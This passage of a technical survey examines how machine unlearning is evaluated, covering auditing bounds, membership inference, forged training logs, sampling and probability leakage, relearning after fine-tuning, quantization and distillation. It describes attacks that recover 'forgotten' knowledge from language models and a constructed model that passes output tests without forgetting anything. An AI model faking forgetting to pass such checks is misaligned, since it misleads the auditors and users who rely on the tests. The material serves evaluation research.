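Perfect unlearning should give a JS-ratio near 0 and an in-range rate near 1. On Perm-MNIST, where each task is to recognise handwritten digits after a different scrambling of the pixels, three of the methods scored as follows.

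| Method | Distance within | Distance across | JS-ratio | In-range rate | Accuracy on kept tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 0.07 | 0.66 | 8.82 | 0 | 93.9% |
| LSF | 0.06 | 0.49 | 7.49 | 0 | 91.2% |
| CLPU-DER++ | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 93.5% |

DER++ normally preserves old skills by continuing to train on stored examples. To make it forget a task, Liu and colleagues deleted that task's stored examples and trained the network to give every class the same probability. LSF comes from earlier work that defines forgetting as predicting as wrongly as possible on the removed data. Both methods produced models that were far from those that had never been trained on the task.

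CLPU-DER++ is Liu and colleagues' own method. When a user marks a task as temporary, the agent copies its main network and trains only the copy on that task. To forget the task, it deletes the copy and the stored examples. Unlearning is exact because the main network never learned from the task, but each temporary task requires an extra network. The method's good score mainly confirms that the test detects exact unlearning.

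The two groups can get a good score even if their distributions differ. Suppose half of all retrained models answer a query with a certain "yes" and half with a certain "no", while unlearned models always answer "yes". Two retrained models disagree half the time, and so do a retrained model and an unlearned one. The average distance is 1/2 in both cases, which gives a JS-ratio of 0 and an in-range rate of 1. But an observer who gets a "no" knows that the model was retrained, so no (ε, δ)-guarantee holds with δ below 1/2. Also measuring the distances between unlearned models would reveal the difference, because those distances are all zero.

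A test with five models per group can also miss rare failures. If unlearning leaves an obvious trace in one run out of 20, there is a 77% chance that none of five runs will show it.

### Finding the missing class

Making a model answer badly on forgotten data is a common shortcut, but the results for DER++ and LSF suggest that it doesn't hide the deletion. Bad answers are easiest to notice when an operator removes a whole class. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, training on random labels lowered accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 76% to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 75%. Anyone with a few labelled pictures of each class could work out which one had been removed.

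The paper, from April 2026, also describes a black-box attack that needs no pictures. For each class, the attacker starts with images of random noise and keeps those to which the model assigns the highest probability for that class. The attacker then combines and alters them over many generations. By the end of the search, the model's confidence tends to be high for a class it retains and lower for one it has forgotten.

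When one class out of ten was missing, this attack correctly labeled an average of about 78% of the classes as kept or forgotten. The paper compares this with 50% for random guessing, but answering "kept" every time would score 90%. With three classes missing, the attack scored about 76%, while always answering "kept" would score 70%. These results are weak evidence that a black-box adversary could find the missing class without pictures. A white-box version, which uses gradients to find better images, scored about 98% with one class missing.

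The white-box attack worked just as well on fully retrained networks, so its success doesn't show that unlearning failed. A classifier retrained without any pictures of dogs rarely predicts "dog". An output guarantee requires only that the unlearned model's predictions match those of the retrained classifier, so it can't hide the removal of a whole class.

### Testing one record at a time

Membership inference lets a tester look for traces of a single deleted record. Many evaluations apply the same rule to every record, such as concluding that a model trained on a record if its confidence is above 80%. Suppose models are 99% confident about an easy image whether or not they trained on it, but 70% confident about a hard image if they trained on it and 30% if they did not. The rule classifies the easy image as a training record even when the model did not train on it, and misses the hard image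 even when the model did.

A per-record attack instead compares the model's confidence with that of other models trained with and without the same record. If an unlearned model is 62% confident about the hard image, the image probably still influences it. Hayes and colleagues argued for such attacks in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024). They found that the usual attacks overstated how private unlearning was, and that some unlearning methods protected certain records while exposing others more.

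### Turning an attack into a bound on ε

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, from July 2026, uses per-record attacks to calculate a lower bound on ε. In the simplest version, the auditor tosses a coin to choose one of two batches of data. The operator's code trains on the retain set and the chosen batch, then unlearns that batch. The auditor queries the final model and guesses which batch the code unlearned.

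If the method satisfies its guarantee with δ = 0, the unlearned model must be within ε of the same reference, which trained on neither batch, whichever batch the coin selects. The two possible results are then within 2ε of each other, so the auditor can guess correctly with probability at most e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)). If the auditor is right 90% of the time, ε must be at least 1.1, apart from sampling error. The full audit uses more batches, trains the model on a random half of them, and lets the auditor skip batches it is unsure about.

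The auditor sees only the unlearned model's predictions, but knows both algorithms, the initial weights and the order of the training data. The auditor can also run the code as often as necessary. The only unknowns are which batches the code used and the remaining random numbers, such as added noise. Few outsiders know this much, but a certified guarantee is supposed to hold even against someone who does.

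The table shows the lower bounds, at 95% confidence, for three methods applied to an image classifier and a small language model. The classifier's forget set is a random sample.

| Method | Lower bound on ε, CIFAR-100 | Lower bound on ε, Shakespeare text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Newton-style update with noise | 142.5 | 4.2 |

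The Newton-style method has a certificate for convex losses, but neural networks have nonconvex ones. The audit's bound of 142.5 for this method reveals a problem that someone who read only the theorem might have missed.

Bounds this large rule out any useful guarantee with δ = 0, but an auditor can reach them without recognising every record. On CIFAR-100, the auditor guessed on 3,000 of 4,500 images. By the audit's formula, getting about 66% of those guesses right is enough for a bound of 80. The guarantee covers the whole forget set at once, so a small advantage on each of thousands of records adds up to a large ε.

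For two certified methods, Rewind-to-Delete and model clipping, the audit found only small bounds. These don't confirm the methods' certificates, because the bound for model clipping stayed near zero even when the researchers set its target ε to 100,000, which offers no protection. Either the method leaks much less than its proof allows or the attack is too weak to detect the leakage. The audit of model clipping also used only six large batches and 100 runs, so the formula can't give a bound above about 3.2, even if every guess is right. The numbers for certified and uncertified methods are therefore not directly comparable.

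The audit also assumes δ = 0, so a large bound disproves an (ε, 0)-guarantee. Methods that add Gaussian noise need a positive δ, and the bound doesn't strictly disprove their (ε, δ)-guarantees.

### When a model forgets too much

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning as a game. The adversary chooses a dataset, receives a model trained on it, and chooses the forget set. The challenger then produces an unlearned model and a retrained one, and lets the adversary query both without saying which is which. A method achieves "computational unlearning" if no efficient adversary can pick out the unlearned model with a probability noticeably above 1/2.

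The experiments tested four methods on CIFAR-10, with 128 trials for each size of forget set. The adversary used either a membership inference score or the KL divergence between each model's predictions and the original model's on noisy copies of the forget images. It won more than 60% of the time at every size tested, and it won every time when the forget set was an entire class.

Three of the methods were heuristics without guarantees. They generally gave the forgotten images lower membership scores than retraining did, except for one method when the forget set had more than 30 images. The adversary could therefore guess that the model with the lower score was the unlearned one. A retrained model still makes confident predictions on some images it never saw, so an unusually low score can reveal the deletion. Yet researchers often treat the lowest membership score as the best result, and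 some design their methods to minimise it.

The fourth method adds noise to the parameters to obtain a certificate, and the adversary identified the unlearned model every time at every noise level tested. The retrained model in the game has no added noise, so this result doesn't contradict a certificate that assumes the same noise on both models.

The game is stricter than most guarantees. An (ε, δ)-guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0 would allow the adversary to win up to 73% of the time. Brimhall and colleagues show that using differential privacy to meet their definition would leave a model no more useful than an untrained one. They also prove that no deterministic unlearning method can meet it if training is random, because the adversary can run the method on the original model and see which candidate matches. That proof relies on the adversary having the original model, which someone who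 sees only the current release's predictions does not have.

### Testing without a retrained model

All these tests require the tester to train extra models, which is what unlearning is supposed to avoid. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, examined whether a test can work without a retrained reference model. They used nine small language models with five random seeds each, giving 45 cases, and taught each model four invented facts to forget and four to keep. To check the tests, they also trained a reference model for each case without the facts to be forgotten.

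Even with a reference, the result of a test depends on the choice of queries. Some unlearned models matched the reference well on the phrasings used in training but still retained the facts when they were phrased differently. On new phrasings, their average loss on these facts was 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned.

Yang and Yeung's main test therefore uses new phrasings of the facts. For each forget fact, it subtracts the loss of the base model, which never learned the fact, from the loss of the unlearned model. It does the same for invented facts that none of the models learned, and rejects the unlearned model if the differences are significantly lower for the forget facts. The test rejected models that still had all their knowledge in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44.

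The result depended heavily on the number of comparison facts. With four forget facts and four comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, but the test needed 1/400 or less because it corrected for up to 20 candidates at once. It therefore could not have rejected any model, however much that model remembered, and all 820 candidates passed. With 16 comparison facts, the test rejected 498 of them.

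Passing this test shows only that the test found no leftover knowledge, so Yang and Yeung added two requirements. A model's loss on the kept facts could be at most 0.5 nats, and after the model relearned the forgotten facts, its loss had to be within 0.5 nats of the original model's. These limits were too strict for the models tested. The retrained reference met all three requirements in only one of the 45 cases, and even the original model, which had learned the kept facts, met the limit on them in only four.

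Yang and Yeung then based the limits on the retrained reference's own scores and on the variation between repeated retraining runs. The revised test accepted at least one unlearned model in 15 cases and gave no verdict in the other 30. Of the 38 models it accepted, 29 belonged to the family whose retraining runs varied most and whose limits were loosest. The revised test also needs the retrained reference that the original test was supposed to replace.

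Yang and Yeung also tried to fool the tests with a model that had not forgotten anything but applied a fixed penalty to the words of the answers it was supposed to forget. In 12 of the 45 cases, this model passed every test that used only outputs. They conclude that catching it requires access to the parameters or a test of how quickly the model relearns the facts.

A more basic problem is that a tester without a retrained model may not know how much the model should forget. On the TOFU benchmark, a retrained model can partly predict the forgotten answers from the style of the remaining ones, so its loss on them is about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 for unfamiliar facts. The test requires forgotten facts to look unfamiliar, so it rejected every candidate. Yang and Yeung prove more generally that if two situations look the same to the tester but retraining would leave different amounts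 of knowledge, no rule based on those observations can be right in both.

### Forged training logs

Since queries cannot settle the question, a regulator might ask the operator for the model's parameters or for a log of its training. The log would list the batch of data used in each step and the parameters after it. The regulator could repeat each step and accept the log if the results matched within a small tolerance, because different hardware gives slightly different results.

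*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a dishonest operator can forge such a log without changing the model. Gradient descent uses only the average gradient of each batch, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose Alice's record has a gradient of 0.3 and Bob's has 0.5, while Carol's has 0.2 and Dan's has 0.6. Both pairs average 0.4, so the operator can replace Alice and Bob with Carol and Dan in the log, and anyone who recomputes the step will get the same update.

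Large batches make a training step easier to forge, because averages of many random examples tend to be close together. If σ² is the total variance of a single example's update, the update from a batch of b examples differs from the mean by ε or more with probability at most σ²/(bε²), where ε is a distance, not the parameter of a guarantee. In experiments on MNIST, Thudi and colleagues sampled batches without the deleted record and chose the one that best reproduced the original step. With batches of 1,000, the error was about 0.000001. They tested individual steps of one small network and acknowledge that a stricter check might catch the forgery.

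An operator who trained a model on Alice's record can still produce a valid log of training without it that ends in exactly the same parameters. Showing that the parameters could have come from training without her record therefore doesn't prove unlearning. The parameters alone are even weaker evidence, since they give the regulator no training steps to check.

Thudi and colleagues further argue that forging makes approximate unlearning ill-defined. This is true if unlearning only requires parameters that retraining could also produce, but (ε, δ)-unlearning compares how likely each outcome is. In the earlier example with N(0.1, 1) and N(0, 1), both procedures can produce any parameter value, yet the guarantee still limits how much the probabilities of the outcomes differ between them. Thudi and colleagues reply that an operator could choose the batches so that even the distributions match.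 But the operator would have to choose those batches using the original training runs, which included Alice's record, so the procedure would differ from running the original training algorithm on the retain set.

A proof about an algorithm therefore still holds even if logs can be forged, but the regulator also needs evidence that the operator ran that algorithm. Thudi and colleagues say the same about certified methods. Querying the model can still help, because forging a log doesn't change the model's predictions. If a per-record attack recognised Alice's record before the supposed deletion, it will still recognise it afterwards.

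Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which would let the operator prove which data went into each step. They warn that this is not enough, because the operator could find the replacement batches first and then run a verifiable computation on them. Requiring the operator to draw batches using random numbers supplied by someone else would block this attack, since a forger needs to choose the batches.

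## Has a language model forgotten if it only stops giving the answer?

Yang and Yeung's penalised model sometimes passed every output test although it had forgotten nothing. Much of what researchers call unlearning in language models works similarly. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that are now both called unlearning. Removal takes the influence of chosen training data out of a model's parameters. Suppression stops a system from showing content that its parameters may still hold.

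Removal does not guarantee suppression. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can draw a close likeness of Mickey Mouse because its data included people's own photographs of the character. A language model that never saw Alice's medical records may still guess her illness from her address and age if it trained on many similar people's records. Neither case is a failure of removal, since a model retrained without the removed data would do the same. Most methods for language models attempt only suppression, which does not guarantee removal either.

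### Where the methods act

Some methods leave the model unchanged and alter the system around it. An input filter blocks certain questions, an output filter blocks certain answers, and a system prompt adds the operator's instructions to every conversation. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to detect what it blocks, so the operator may need to keep the information that someone wanted deleted. A filter also does nothing about a document in a retrieval store unless the answer passes through the filter.

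Other methods adjust the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) runs two auxiliary models beside the main one and uses them to correct its scores. The main model's weights don't change, so anyone who obtained them could run the model without the correction.

Most research methods fine-tune the weights. They typically minimise

(loss on the forget set) + α · (loss on the retain set),

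where the first term penalises remembering, the second protects everything else, and α sets the balance. Gradient ascent makes the forget text less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does this more gently, by lowering the text's likelihood relative to the original model. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it reads forget text. Bogen and colleagues count such methods as suppression too, because changing the weights does not guarantee that the data's influence has gone.

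### One answer or many

Benchmarks usually test an unlearned model with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step and so always gives the same answer. Most deployed systems sample tokens instead. If the forgotten answer has a probability of 3%, greedy decoding may never show it, but a user who asks 100 times has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model appeared to have forgotten under greedy decoding, but sampling produced correct answers. They calculated an upper confidence limit on the probability that the next answer would leak. For 38% of the questions, this limit was above 10%.

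An upper limit above 10% can come from a small sample, even if the model rarely leaks. If 20 sampled answers contain no leaks, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. With 1,000 clean answers, it falls to 0.3%. The result shows that greedy decoding missed some leaks, but a tester needs the counts to know how common they were.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that at least one of k sampled answers reveals the forgotten fact. They had a model with about a billion parameters answer each question about TOFU's fictitious authors 200 times, and used another model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one.

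| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The retrained model was never trained on these authors, yet it gave the right answer to most questions within 128 attempts. Many answers are easy to guess. In another test, the question was which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The model retrained without the news article gave the correct answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

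The right comparison for NPO's 74.5% is therefore the retrained model's 62.2%, not zero. NPO closed slightly more than half of the gap between the original and retrained models. LoUK leaked much less than the retrained model when the user asked once, but about the same amount after 128 attempts, so its advantage depends on how many times the adversary asks.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose their own method, RULE, which repeatedly samples the model, adds any leaked answers to the forget set, and trains again. They treat its near-zero leakage as a success, which it is if the aim is suppression. If the aim is to match the retrained model, RULE suppresses far too much, because the retrained model guesses right far more often than RULE's does.

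Interface settings matter as much as the unlearning method, because an operator can make the same weights pass or fail a test by changing one setting. For example, top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. On TOFU, leakage barely rose with the number of answers when p was 0.2, but rose steeply when p was 1.

As a remedy, Scholten and colleagues penalise entropy on the forget questions, which makes the model answer each one nearly the same way every time. In the table, adding this penalty to NPO slightly increased leakage. Even where the penalty works, the uniform answers may reveal the deletion, since a retrained model's guesses would usually vary.

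### Text or probabilities

Some interfaces return token probabilities along with the text. An answer with a probability of one in a million would take about a million samples to find, but a list of probabilities can show it at once.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions. Both refused all 159 held-out questions, such as the capital of Canada. The researchers then offered candidate answers and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". When the true answer was among the candidates, it scored highest 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

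Refusing had clearly not removed the knowledge, but an attacker would have gained little from the leak here. The candidate answers came from a much smaller model, whose most common answer was right 85.2% of the time over all 159 questions. Using the refusing models to choose among the candidates gave the right answer 83.7% of the time. The leak would matter more for facts that no other model can supply.

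Proud and Fram found a similar split after RMU. After the deepest edits, the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions fell to between 47% and 60%, but their yes-or-no probabilities still identified the true answer for every fact tested. All the edits also damaged other abilities more than the researchers had allowed.

### What further training brings back

Anyone who downloads an open model, or pays for fine-tuning access to a hosted one, can train it further. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a standard test that involves training the unlearned model on harmless data that exclude the target facts, then checking whether those facts return. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hu and colleagues found that small amounts of loosely related text could restore models' old behaviour.

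As in the earlier fine-tuning tests, the retrained reference needs the same training as the unlearned model, because it may improve too. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reported this improvement in models of knowledge graphs, which represent facts as links between things.

It is less clear how unrelated the new text can be. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples from the forget set or closely related text fully restored the forgotten knowledge, but unrelated text did not. But related text did not have to be on the same topic, since training on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes the effect to similar syntax in the new and forgotten sentences. The evidence does not support the claim that any further training restores all the forgotten knowledge.

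A model may also fail to relearn because unlearning has ruined it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. The model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and the one unlearned with an adaptive version of RMU regained 30. Models that recovered little and whose general behaviour had changed greatly had already collapsed before retraining.

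Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the most extensive evidence in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. They examined 398 publicly available models that had unlearned some of TOFU's authors by one of eight methods. For questions where a model no longer produced the author's name, they looked for the name in its middle layers, using a technique that translates internal activations into likely words. A score of 0 means the name was as accessible as in the retrained reference, and 1 means it was as accessible as in the original model. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above 0.

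They then trained a sample of these models on some of the forgotten authors and asked them about others, giving the retrained reference the same training. Models with more accessible names needed fewer steps to recover (rank correlation −0.70). Accessibility correlated more weakly, at 0.35, with the number of facts that came back beyond those the reference picked up. The measure could not predict which individual facts would return.

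Unlearning with RMU or GradDiff was "deep" under some training settings and "shallow" under others, according to a separate test of how far it had disrupted the stored facts. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method and version | Forgotten facts that returned |
|---|---|
| GradDiff, deep | 2.5% |
| GradDiff, shallow | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep | 0% |
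| RMU, shallow | 69.5% |

The deep GradDiff models were also more useful on other questions than the shallow ones, so their resistance was not simply a sign of collapse. Fine-tuning can therefore do more than suppress, at least for invented facts that a model learned recently. However, when Song and colleagues trained models directly to lower the accessibility score, the share of facts that returned rose from 28% to 39%, even though the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55.

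Removing a skill seems harder. Proud and Fram tried to make Qwen3-8B unable to write programs in Perl without harming its Python or Bash. Five models with edits to a single layer met the study's limits, but all five regained at least half of their lost performance after training on a handful of examples. None of the methods they tested, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, both removed an ability selectively and withstood such attacks. They conclude that unlearning after training cannot by itself establish that a model's weights are safe to release. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls true forgetting in large language models an open challenge.

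### Rounding the weights

Quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, can bring back forgotten text without any further training. Operators often quantise models to save memory and computation. If an operator tests only the full-precision model and then serves a 4-bit version, the tests do not cover the outputs that black-box users receive.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, explain the danger with simple arithmetic. With N bits, quantisation rounds each weight to a multiple of

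Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight is 200, the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they become about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of it survives. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to protect the model's other abilities, so the unlearned model and the original can end up almost identical at 4 bits.

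The models continued passages from the Harry Potter novels, which were the forget set. The table shows how closely their continuations matched the original text, with 100 meaning a complete match.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with retain-set protection | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with retain-set protection | 0.4 | 66.0 |

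Across the unlearning methods that protected the retain set, models kept an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% when quantized to 4 bits. Quantizing to 8 bits hardly changed the scores. Gradient ascent without this protection scored zero at every precision, but it also destroyed the model's knowledge of the retain set.

Rounding is post-processing, so a guarantee about the model's parameters would still hold after it. The retrained model's score barely changed after rounding, but scores rose sharply for models that had seemed to forget about as much or more. Lucky guesses cannot explain these results, although they could explain the sampling results.

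More recent methods have largely fixed this weakness. *QUAIL* (2026) forces larger differences between the unlearned and original outputs so that the changes survive rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting holds at both 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), word-for-word recall of news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8 at 4 bits. Further training may still undo forgetting that survives quantisation.

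Rounding a model's weights can hide recovery too. When Proud and Fram retrained a model very gently on Perl and then converted it from 32 to 16 bits, 82% of the recovered performance disappeared. After stronger retraining, almost all of the recovered performance survived the conversion, so lower precision is not a defence. But testers can wrongly conclude that a model has forgotten, or that it hasn't, unless they test the version people will use.

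### Training a fresh model on the outputs

If old knowledge survives in the weights, an operator can discard the weights and keep only the outputs. Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". When the student starts from random weights, information can reach it only along the chain

forget set → teacher → teacher's outputs → student.

A student model trained on an unlearned teacher's outputs can learn no more about the forget set than those outputs and its other training data contain. If the other data, the choice of texts and the student's starting weights do not depend on the forget set, training the student is a form of post-processing of the teacher's outputs. An output guarantee that covers everything the student trains on then also applies to the student's parameters. That guarantee is relative to a student trained on the outputs of a teacher retrained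 without the forget set.

In the earlier a·b·x example, students trained from the same random start on the same inputs would be identical whether their teacher had weights (2, 0.5) or (1, 1), so further training could no longer distinguish them.

Suppressing the text is not enough, however, because students usually train on the teacher's full probabilities. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teachers memorised random labels. Students trained on the teachers' scores for some examples could also learn the labels of others they had never seen. With a linear model, this can happen because enough exact scores determine all the teacher's weights, which encode whatever it memorised.

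*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tests the approach on language models with 100 million parameters. Some had to forget Korean but keep English, and others had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The researchers applied three standard unlearning methods and distilled each resulting model into a new one that started with random weights. They then trained the new models on the forgotten material for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded the fastest recovery.

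The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained from the start without the unwanted data. The benefit was smaller when the teacher was poor. In arithmetic, RMU's teacher scored 62% on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget. A method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible produced a teacher that scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning better than RMU's. *DUET* (2026) also found that an overly aggressive gradient-ascent teacher passed its loss of general knowledge on to its student without producing effective forgetting.

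The student needs to start from fresh weights. *Divergence Decoding* proposes training the original model to reproduce the corrected scores, which avoids running three models at once, but this student starts from the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, students that started this way quickly relearned their old skills, even though their outputs had matched those of a model that never had them.

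Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the same paper proposes a compromise called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) · (suppressed weights) + α · β · (random noise),

where α controls how much of the old model remains and β scales the noise. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to label all of it. The labelling advantage is large for a broad skill, but much smaller for a deletion request that already lists the records to remove.

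UNDO's student inherits part of the old weights whenever α is below 1, so the argument that information passes only through the outputs no longer applies. This is clearest in the test on Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion parameters. That test used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise, so the student starts with everything the suppressed model held.

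Even so, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge in every configuration tested on Gemma. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and usefulness. The researchers suspect they trained too little, because the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

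## Should forgetting be defined by what the model outputs?

People who ask for deletion may care more about what a system outputs about them than about how closely it resembles a retrained model. Alkhatib and colleagues compare two models. The first was never trained on Alice's data but may still reveal private facts about her. The second was trained on her data, but its operator can certify that it doesn't reveal those facts. They prefer the second, and argue that researchers should define unlearning by how often a system produces unwanted outputs, without comparing it to a retrained model.

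Two of their objections to the retraining standard leave (ε, δ)-guarantees intact: similar parameters can behave differently, and operators can forge training logs. The third, that even a retrained model may produce the output someone wanted removed, is harder to dismiss.

### Output control

Their definition uses a grading function g, which compares a model's answer with the true answer and gives better answers higher scores. An answer is admissible if it scores at least λ. Let f be the unlearned model, and let a equal 1 for an admissible answer and 0 for any other. For 0 ≤ α ≤ β ≤ 1, the model satisfies (α, β)-output-control unlearning if

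P_r[a(f(X), Y) = 1] ≥ 1 − α and P_f[a(f(X), Y) = 0] ≥ β.

P_r is the distribution of questions X and their true answers Y for data like the retain set, and P_f is the same for data like the forget set. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, the model must succeed on at least 95% of examples from P_r and fail on at least 90% of examples from P_f.

β has to be well above α for this to mean anything. At α = β = 0.05, a model that succeeds on exactly 95% of all examples passes without forgetting anything.

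Alkhatib and colleagues intend the definition to work whether g measures correctness or harm, but it works only for correctness. If g gives high scores to harmless answers, the second condition requires harmful answers on forgotten data at least a fraction β of the time. If g gives high scores to harmful answers, the first condition requires harmful answers on retained data. An operator who wants to limit harm needs a different grading function for each condition, or an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers.

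Alkhatib and colleagues give examples of such limits, including a probability of at most 1% that a system reveals a user's private information. An operator can certify a rate like this by sampling. If a model gives no unwanted answers to 299 independent test queries, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate for queries of that kind is below 1%. This doesn't require a retrained model, which is an advantage when retraining costs too much.

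The operator may reach the target by any means, including changing the weights or filtering the answers. Output control therefore permits suppression, but it also sets a measurable target, which a filter alone doesn't do.

### The version with prediction sets

*Conformal Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay, 2025) provides the main worked-out case. It uses conformal prediction, which returns every label whose score is within a threshold. Suppose a classifier gives a picture probabilities of 50% for cat, 30% for fox, 15% for dog and 5% for lynx. If each label's score is one minus its probability and the threshold is 0.9, the prediction set C(X) contains cat, fox and dog. If the animal is a fox, the classifier's top answer is wrong, but the set still "covers" (contains) the true label.

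In this version, an admissible answer is a set that covers the true label, so the two conditions become

P_r[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α and P_f[Y ∉ C(X)] ≥ β.

The second probability is the miscoverage on forgotten data. An operator could raise it to 1 by returning an empty set for every forgotten input, but would need to recognise those inputs.

Conformal prediction also limits how large β can be. If forgotten kinds of data make up the same fraction π_f of the calibration records as of the queries, the usual guarantee is that sets miss the true label at most a fraction α of the time overall. Misses on forgotten data alone contribute at least π_f · β to this miss rate, so π_f · β cannot exceed α. With α = 0.05 and forgotten data making up 20% of queries, β can be at most 25%.

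Alkhatib and colleagues use prediction sets to argue that even retraining may not make a model forget. In their ImageNet experiment, retraining lowered accuracy on the forget set from 84.1% to 33.1% but raised miscoverage only from 6% to 8%, with a target of 5%. Their table labels the miscoverage values, 0.06 and 0.08, as percentages, but they are almost certainly fractions, because *Conformal Unlearning* reports similar results, such as 0.09 for a retrained model, as fractions.

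They call this "fake unlearning". But a classifier that had never seen a label could hardly be right a third of the time, so the remaining images probably included others with the same labels. The retrained model covers forgotten images because it learned their labels from other images, just as a model can recognise a deleted circle after seeing other circles. By the retraining standard, nothing is left to remove.

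Coverage is also a poor measure of how much a set reveals. A set containing every label always includes the correct one but gives no information about the picture. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, prediction sets averaged about 20 of the 100 labels, which would still leave a user many to choose from. *Conformal Unlearning* therefore also proposes counting only sets below a chosen size.

### What matching a retrained model leaves in place

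A parameter guarantee carries over to the outputs, but it ensures only that they are distributed like the retrained model's outputs. If the retrained model gives some output with probability h, the unlearned model must give it with probability between (h − δ)/e^ε and e^ε · h + δ.

Suppose a retrained image generator draws a protected cartoon character in 60% of its responses to a certain prompt. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the unlearned generator must draw it between 54% and 66% of the time. The guarantee therefore rules out an unlearned model that rarely draws the character.

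Alkhatib and colleagues use CommonCanvas, the generator that drew Mickey Mouse, to illustrate the problem. In their tests, it also drew recognisable pictures of SpongeBob, Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man. They write that its training data contained no copyrighted images of these characters, but they also show a picture from the dataset for each character.

CommonCanvas isn't a retrained model in the usual sense, because nobody trained an earlier version on the characters and then deleted them, but it does show that leaving out official images may not be enough. An operator could add fans' photographs to the forget set and retrain again, but would first have to find them all. Removing content by listing records becomes less practical as the content spreads.

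Retraining remains a sensible standard for a single person's record. *Conformal Unlearning* accepts this, calling approximating a retrained model "a suitable strategy" when the forget set is random or consists of particular records. Its own definition is for groups with something in common, such as a discontinued product category. The 2026 paper argues for output control much more broadly, but its evidence doesn't show that Alice would be better off if a model had to fail on her record more often than a retrained model does.

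### When failure reveals the deletion

Requiring a model to fail on at least a fraction β of the forgotten data can conflict with privacy. Let r be the retrained model's failure rate on that data. An output guarantee limits the unlearned model's failure rate to e^ε · r + δ, so no model can satisfy both the requirement and the guarantee if β is above that limit. With r = 8%, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the limit is 8.8%. An operator who chose β = 50% would have to give up the guarantee.

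An adversary could exploit this with few queries. Suppose the unlearned model misses the true label on half of all forgotten images and the retrained model on 8%, independently for each image. The adversary queries ten forgotten images and guesses "unlearned" if the model misses at least three. It would make that guess about 95% of the time with the unlearned model and 4% with the retrained one.

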